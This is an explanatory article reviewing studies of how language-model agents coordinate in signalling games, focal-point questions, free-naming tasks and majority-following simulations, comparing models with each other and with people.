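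The prompt instructed the agents to score as highly as possible with independently developed partners. Even so, the models often invented a code. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was safe. It still tried for the 10, using "on" for cat and reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took dog to be the natural meaning of "on", reasoning that a light is a kind of warning.

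Code agents disagreed in a similar way. Some listed "on" before "off" and matched it with cat, which comes before dog in the alphabet. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so cat went with "off". Five models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) wrote programs that averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles. When programs from different models played the two roles, the average was −0.51, slightly worse than never using the light and much worse than removing the wall.

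Hayler and colleagues also asked text agents for the same move 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did best, nearly always removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob.

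More reasoning has mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often concluded that its partner shared its code. Three later models improved with more effort, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each model removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
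| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, and these results give little basis for predicting how the newer models would play.

### Changing the words but not the game

Renaming the signals changed the models' choices, so they were not reasoning only from the payoffs. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game for a reward of 1 more often, and did so even more when the whole description was in German.

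Translation also disrupts codes based on alphabetical order. In English, *cat* comes before *dog*, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two agents that both sort the animals alphabetically could therefore use opposite codes if one reads the rules in English and the other in German.

A model might still do well with a copy of itself if it always treats the same code as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it consistently used "on" for cat. To test whether other models could do this, Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also took more risks. The models acted as if they consistently treated one code as natural, but they didn't, and scores fell.

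### A red arrow against an extra 0.01

In Cat and Dog, the payoffs favor a safe answer, while the wording suggests several bad ones. The choice between payoffs and wording is closer in the Semantic Selection game, where one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a big red arrow marks a different lever. Either lever would work if both players chose it.

As with the arrow and the 0.9 lever, the better choice depends on the partner. If the marked lever pays 1 and the partner is sure to pull either it or the 1.01 lever, the marked lever is better when the chance that he follows the arrow is above about 50.2 per cent. The extra 0.01 is tiny compared with the loss from a mismatch, so it mainly serves to make one lever unique, as the arrow also does.

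Among the code agents, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably followed the payoffs across games of this type. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. The other models sometimes followed the payoffs and sometimes the arrow. Gemini's and Claude's choices are both reasonable, and each model would do well with a partner that chose the same way, but together they would score nothing.

Hayler and colleagues built a second game in which the competing cue is alphabetical order. The computer picks one of four columns and shows it only to Alice. She chooses a row from A to D, and Bob sees her row and chooses a column. They score only if he chooses the column the computer picked. In each column, one row pays 1, another pays 1.01 and the other two pay nothing.

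| Column the computer picks | Row that pays 1 | Row that pays 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | D |
| Third | C | A |
| Fourth | D | C |

Alice can use A for column 1, B for column 2 and so on, which always pays 1 if Bob reads it that way. Or she can use the rows that pay 1.01, so that B means column 1 and A means column 3. Either code works perfectly if both players use it, but every row means something different in the other code. Claude Opus 4.5 used the alphabetical code in three of six runs, so it didn't always favour wording over payoffs.

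### When the alphabet helps

Wording can also help players choose between equilibria with equal payoffs. In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making her own. Hayler and colleagues' symmetric version has two codes that are each worth 10. The first player can choose A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Choosing B is safe and earns 8 if the second player responds sensibly.

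Training methods that ignore names get only 8, because the payoffs don't distinguish the two codes. The code agents averaged 9.53 when paired with programs from different models. Nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2, because that keeps both the letters and numbers in order.

In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, only the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. The alphabetical code earns nothing when the first player has card 2 and the second has card 1, so it averages at most 7.5 if all four deals are equally likely. This version is easier for a learner that uses only the payoffs, because it has a unique best solution. But programs from different models averaged only 6.48. GPT-5.2 worked out the best code from the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and the safe option, B, for card 2, calling this natural.

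The benefit of alphabetical order seems to depend on whether the model writes a whole program or chooses one move at a time. When text agents played the symmetric version with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88. Both would have done slightly better by always playing safe, and both failed completely in about a fifth of games. Writing a program may lead a model to produce sorting rules that it doesn't use consistently move by move.

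### Principles in ordinary language

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles and include it in every agent's prompt. They call this a coordination-friendly definition. This approach resembles Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that designers share only high-level ideas.

The handwritten version tells an agent to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agent has to check whether an equivalent code could replace the one it wants to use, and whether two similar players could swap the roles it has assigned to them. These checks are close to a plain-English version of the renaming test. In Cat and Dog, "on" could just as well mean dog, so the agent should remove the wall.

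With this definition in the prompt, text agents consistently did so. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination and ran five games per pairing. The pairings averaged about 3.3 without help, 4.3 after the models read examples of good play in three other games, and exactly 5 with the definition. Code agents from different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46. The definition also led code agents to choose the 1.01 lever over the arrow, although it gives no rule for choosing between payoffs and wording.

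The table shows the average scores of text agents playing with their own copies, with and without the definition.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
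| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −13.00 | −13.72 |

The ten-round game shows the main drawback of giving the models the definition. The game is like Cat and Dog, except that players can learn what a signal meant after one round and use it in later rounds. Without the definition, both models usually did this. With it, they paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 50. For Grok, this removed a 4 per cent risk of serious failure but almost halved its reward.

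In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one consecutive turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. One must go first, but the agents could swap roles, so the definition discourages either from going first. Grok's average improved because the bridge stopped collapsing, but its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent as the agents waited for each other.

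The definition can also exclude a label that agents were using successfully. In Tiny Hanabi, the alphabetical code is arbitrary under the definition, even though nearly every program had used it. Scores for code agents from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in the symmetric version of the game.

Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution better than relying on a code the partner may not share. That is reasonable when a mismatch is very harmful, as with cars, but less so when players can recover from a mistake and learn from it.

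They also automated the search for principles. Over 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 proposed changes, and the search kept versions that helped programs written separately by Grok 4.1 Fast work together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting one-sentence principle is to prefer actions that make sense under several ways a partner might interpret them. It helped Grok more than the handwritten principle did when Grok played as a text agent, and it produced modest gains when different models played together. Neither principle raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

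### Questions that people have answered

Most of Hayler and colleagues' games have an answer that careful reasoning can find, but Aharon and colleagues tested models on questions where success depends on what other players find obvious. They gave more than 20 models the 14 questions from Amsterdam and the 14 from Nottingham that Bardsley and colleagues had given to people. The models included several generations of Llama and Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-oss and GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The main analysis covers seven of the open models, all of which now have newer competitors.

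The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When they only had to pick an option, they agreed with each other more than people did. When they had to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models coordinated better with others from the same family. The table gives the normalised coordination index when the task was to coordinate. Random choices give an index of about 1. The cultural prompt told the models that they and their partner were from the given city.

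| Questions | People | Llama | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen | Qwen, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models answered some of the Nottingham questions differently from people. When people had to match on one of five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers, but nearly always chose Saturday night when given the cultural prompt. Among several prizes, people chose money, while models most often chose chocolate.

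Another question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first, and the cultural prompt didn't help. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to prefer the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The models' index rose to 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 for people, but models that chose Ontario still didn't match people who chose Florida.

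The high scores with the cultural prompt have the same limitation, because they measure how well models agree with each other. Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B. Without the cultural prompt, the mixed group's index on the Nottingham coordination questions was 0.87 lower than the index for people alone. With the prompt, it was 0.49 lower, so the model coordinated better with people, but not as well as people did with each other.

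More reasoning didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Asked to match on one of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, whereas people who had to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000. With the cultural prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

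Models can also use a label when interests conflict. In a game similar to the one with discs on a table, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with recorded choices by students. The model and a student together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that gives each disc to the nearest player. It did much better than the smaller GPT-oss model, but additional reasoning again made little difference.

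### Agreeing too easily

In the studies so far, a model's answers partly reflect the options it is shown and their order. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this by asking participants to name something freely, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. They compared 301 people in the United States with 16 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They collected the answers in November 2025, and all of these developers now have newer models.

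Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others won by matching a partner, and a third group won by giving a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

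Much of the models' success at matching comes from giving similar answers even when they don't have to match, but they also adjust to the task. They chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of answers when any number would do, and in 78.8 per cent when they had to match. Among letters, E rose from fifth most common to half of all answers. People in Mehta and colleagues' experiments made the same shift, from numbers that come to mind easily to one that stands out for a reason.

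These results look much better than those from Cat and Dog, probably because two models match here if they both choose 1. In Cat and Dog, they have to pair "on" and "off" with "cat" and "dog", and agreeing on which word comes first doesn't determine the pairing.

Giving different answers was much harder for the models. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 per cent of the time even when agreeing meant losing. The models could produce enough valid answers to differ. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. Raising the randomness setting seemed to help copies differ a little, but made matching harder. Telling models that they faced an identical copy had little effect on average, although it helped models without extended reasoning to differ.

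This weakness matters in coordination games where players have to take different roles. Hayler and colleagues cite a video in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. In their version of the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that gave priority to the car heading right, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one that made that car wait. Either rule works if both cars follow it, but if they follow different rules, they would block each other or both wait.

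### Following the majority

Agents can also coordinate by seeing each other's choices, even when the options are meaningless. A study led by Giordano De Marzo, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, tested this with ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. According to ScienceAlert, each agent in a simulated group started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

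Most models did so anyway. An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes each model's behaviour by a single number, its majority force β. If m is the difference between the shares of the group choosing each option, an agent chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Suppose 55 per cent of the other agents have chosen the first option, so m is 0.1. With β = 1, the next agent chooses it about 55 per cent of the time, which leaves the split roughly unchanged. With β = 2, the agent chooses it about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow until almost all agents choose the same option. When β is below 1, small majorities fade.

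The majority force is generally weaker in larger groups, which limits how many agents can reach agreement. In tests of what are now old models, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit arises because agents have difficulty noticing a small majority in a long list. When three quarters of the group had chosen an option, agents followed them regardless of group size. On this account, a large group may struggle to start a convention but have no trouble keeping one.

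Agents in these groups respond to other players' choices, much as people respond to a precedent, so they can agree on an option that is worse for everyone. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that later work found that groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into bad conventions through conformity alone, and that reversing the conditions that caused the shift didn't simply undo it. In shared software, for example, agents might keep using an inefficient function because most of the existing code uses it.

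Groups of people and AI agents may settle on different conventions depending on how many agents they contain. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the number of agents in a game where players repeatedly described things to one another. A few agents helped the group agree, because they adapted to the people's way of describing things. With a more even mixture, neither side fully adapted and agreement became unstable. When most members were agents, the group agreed strongly again, but on descriptions the agents had introduced.
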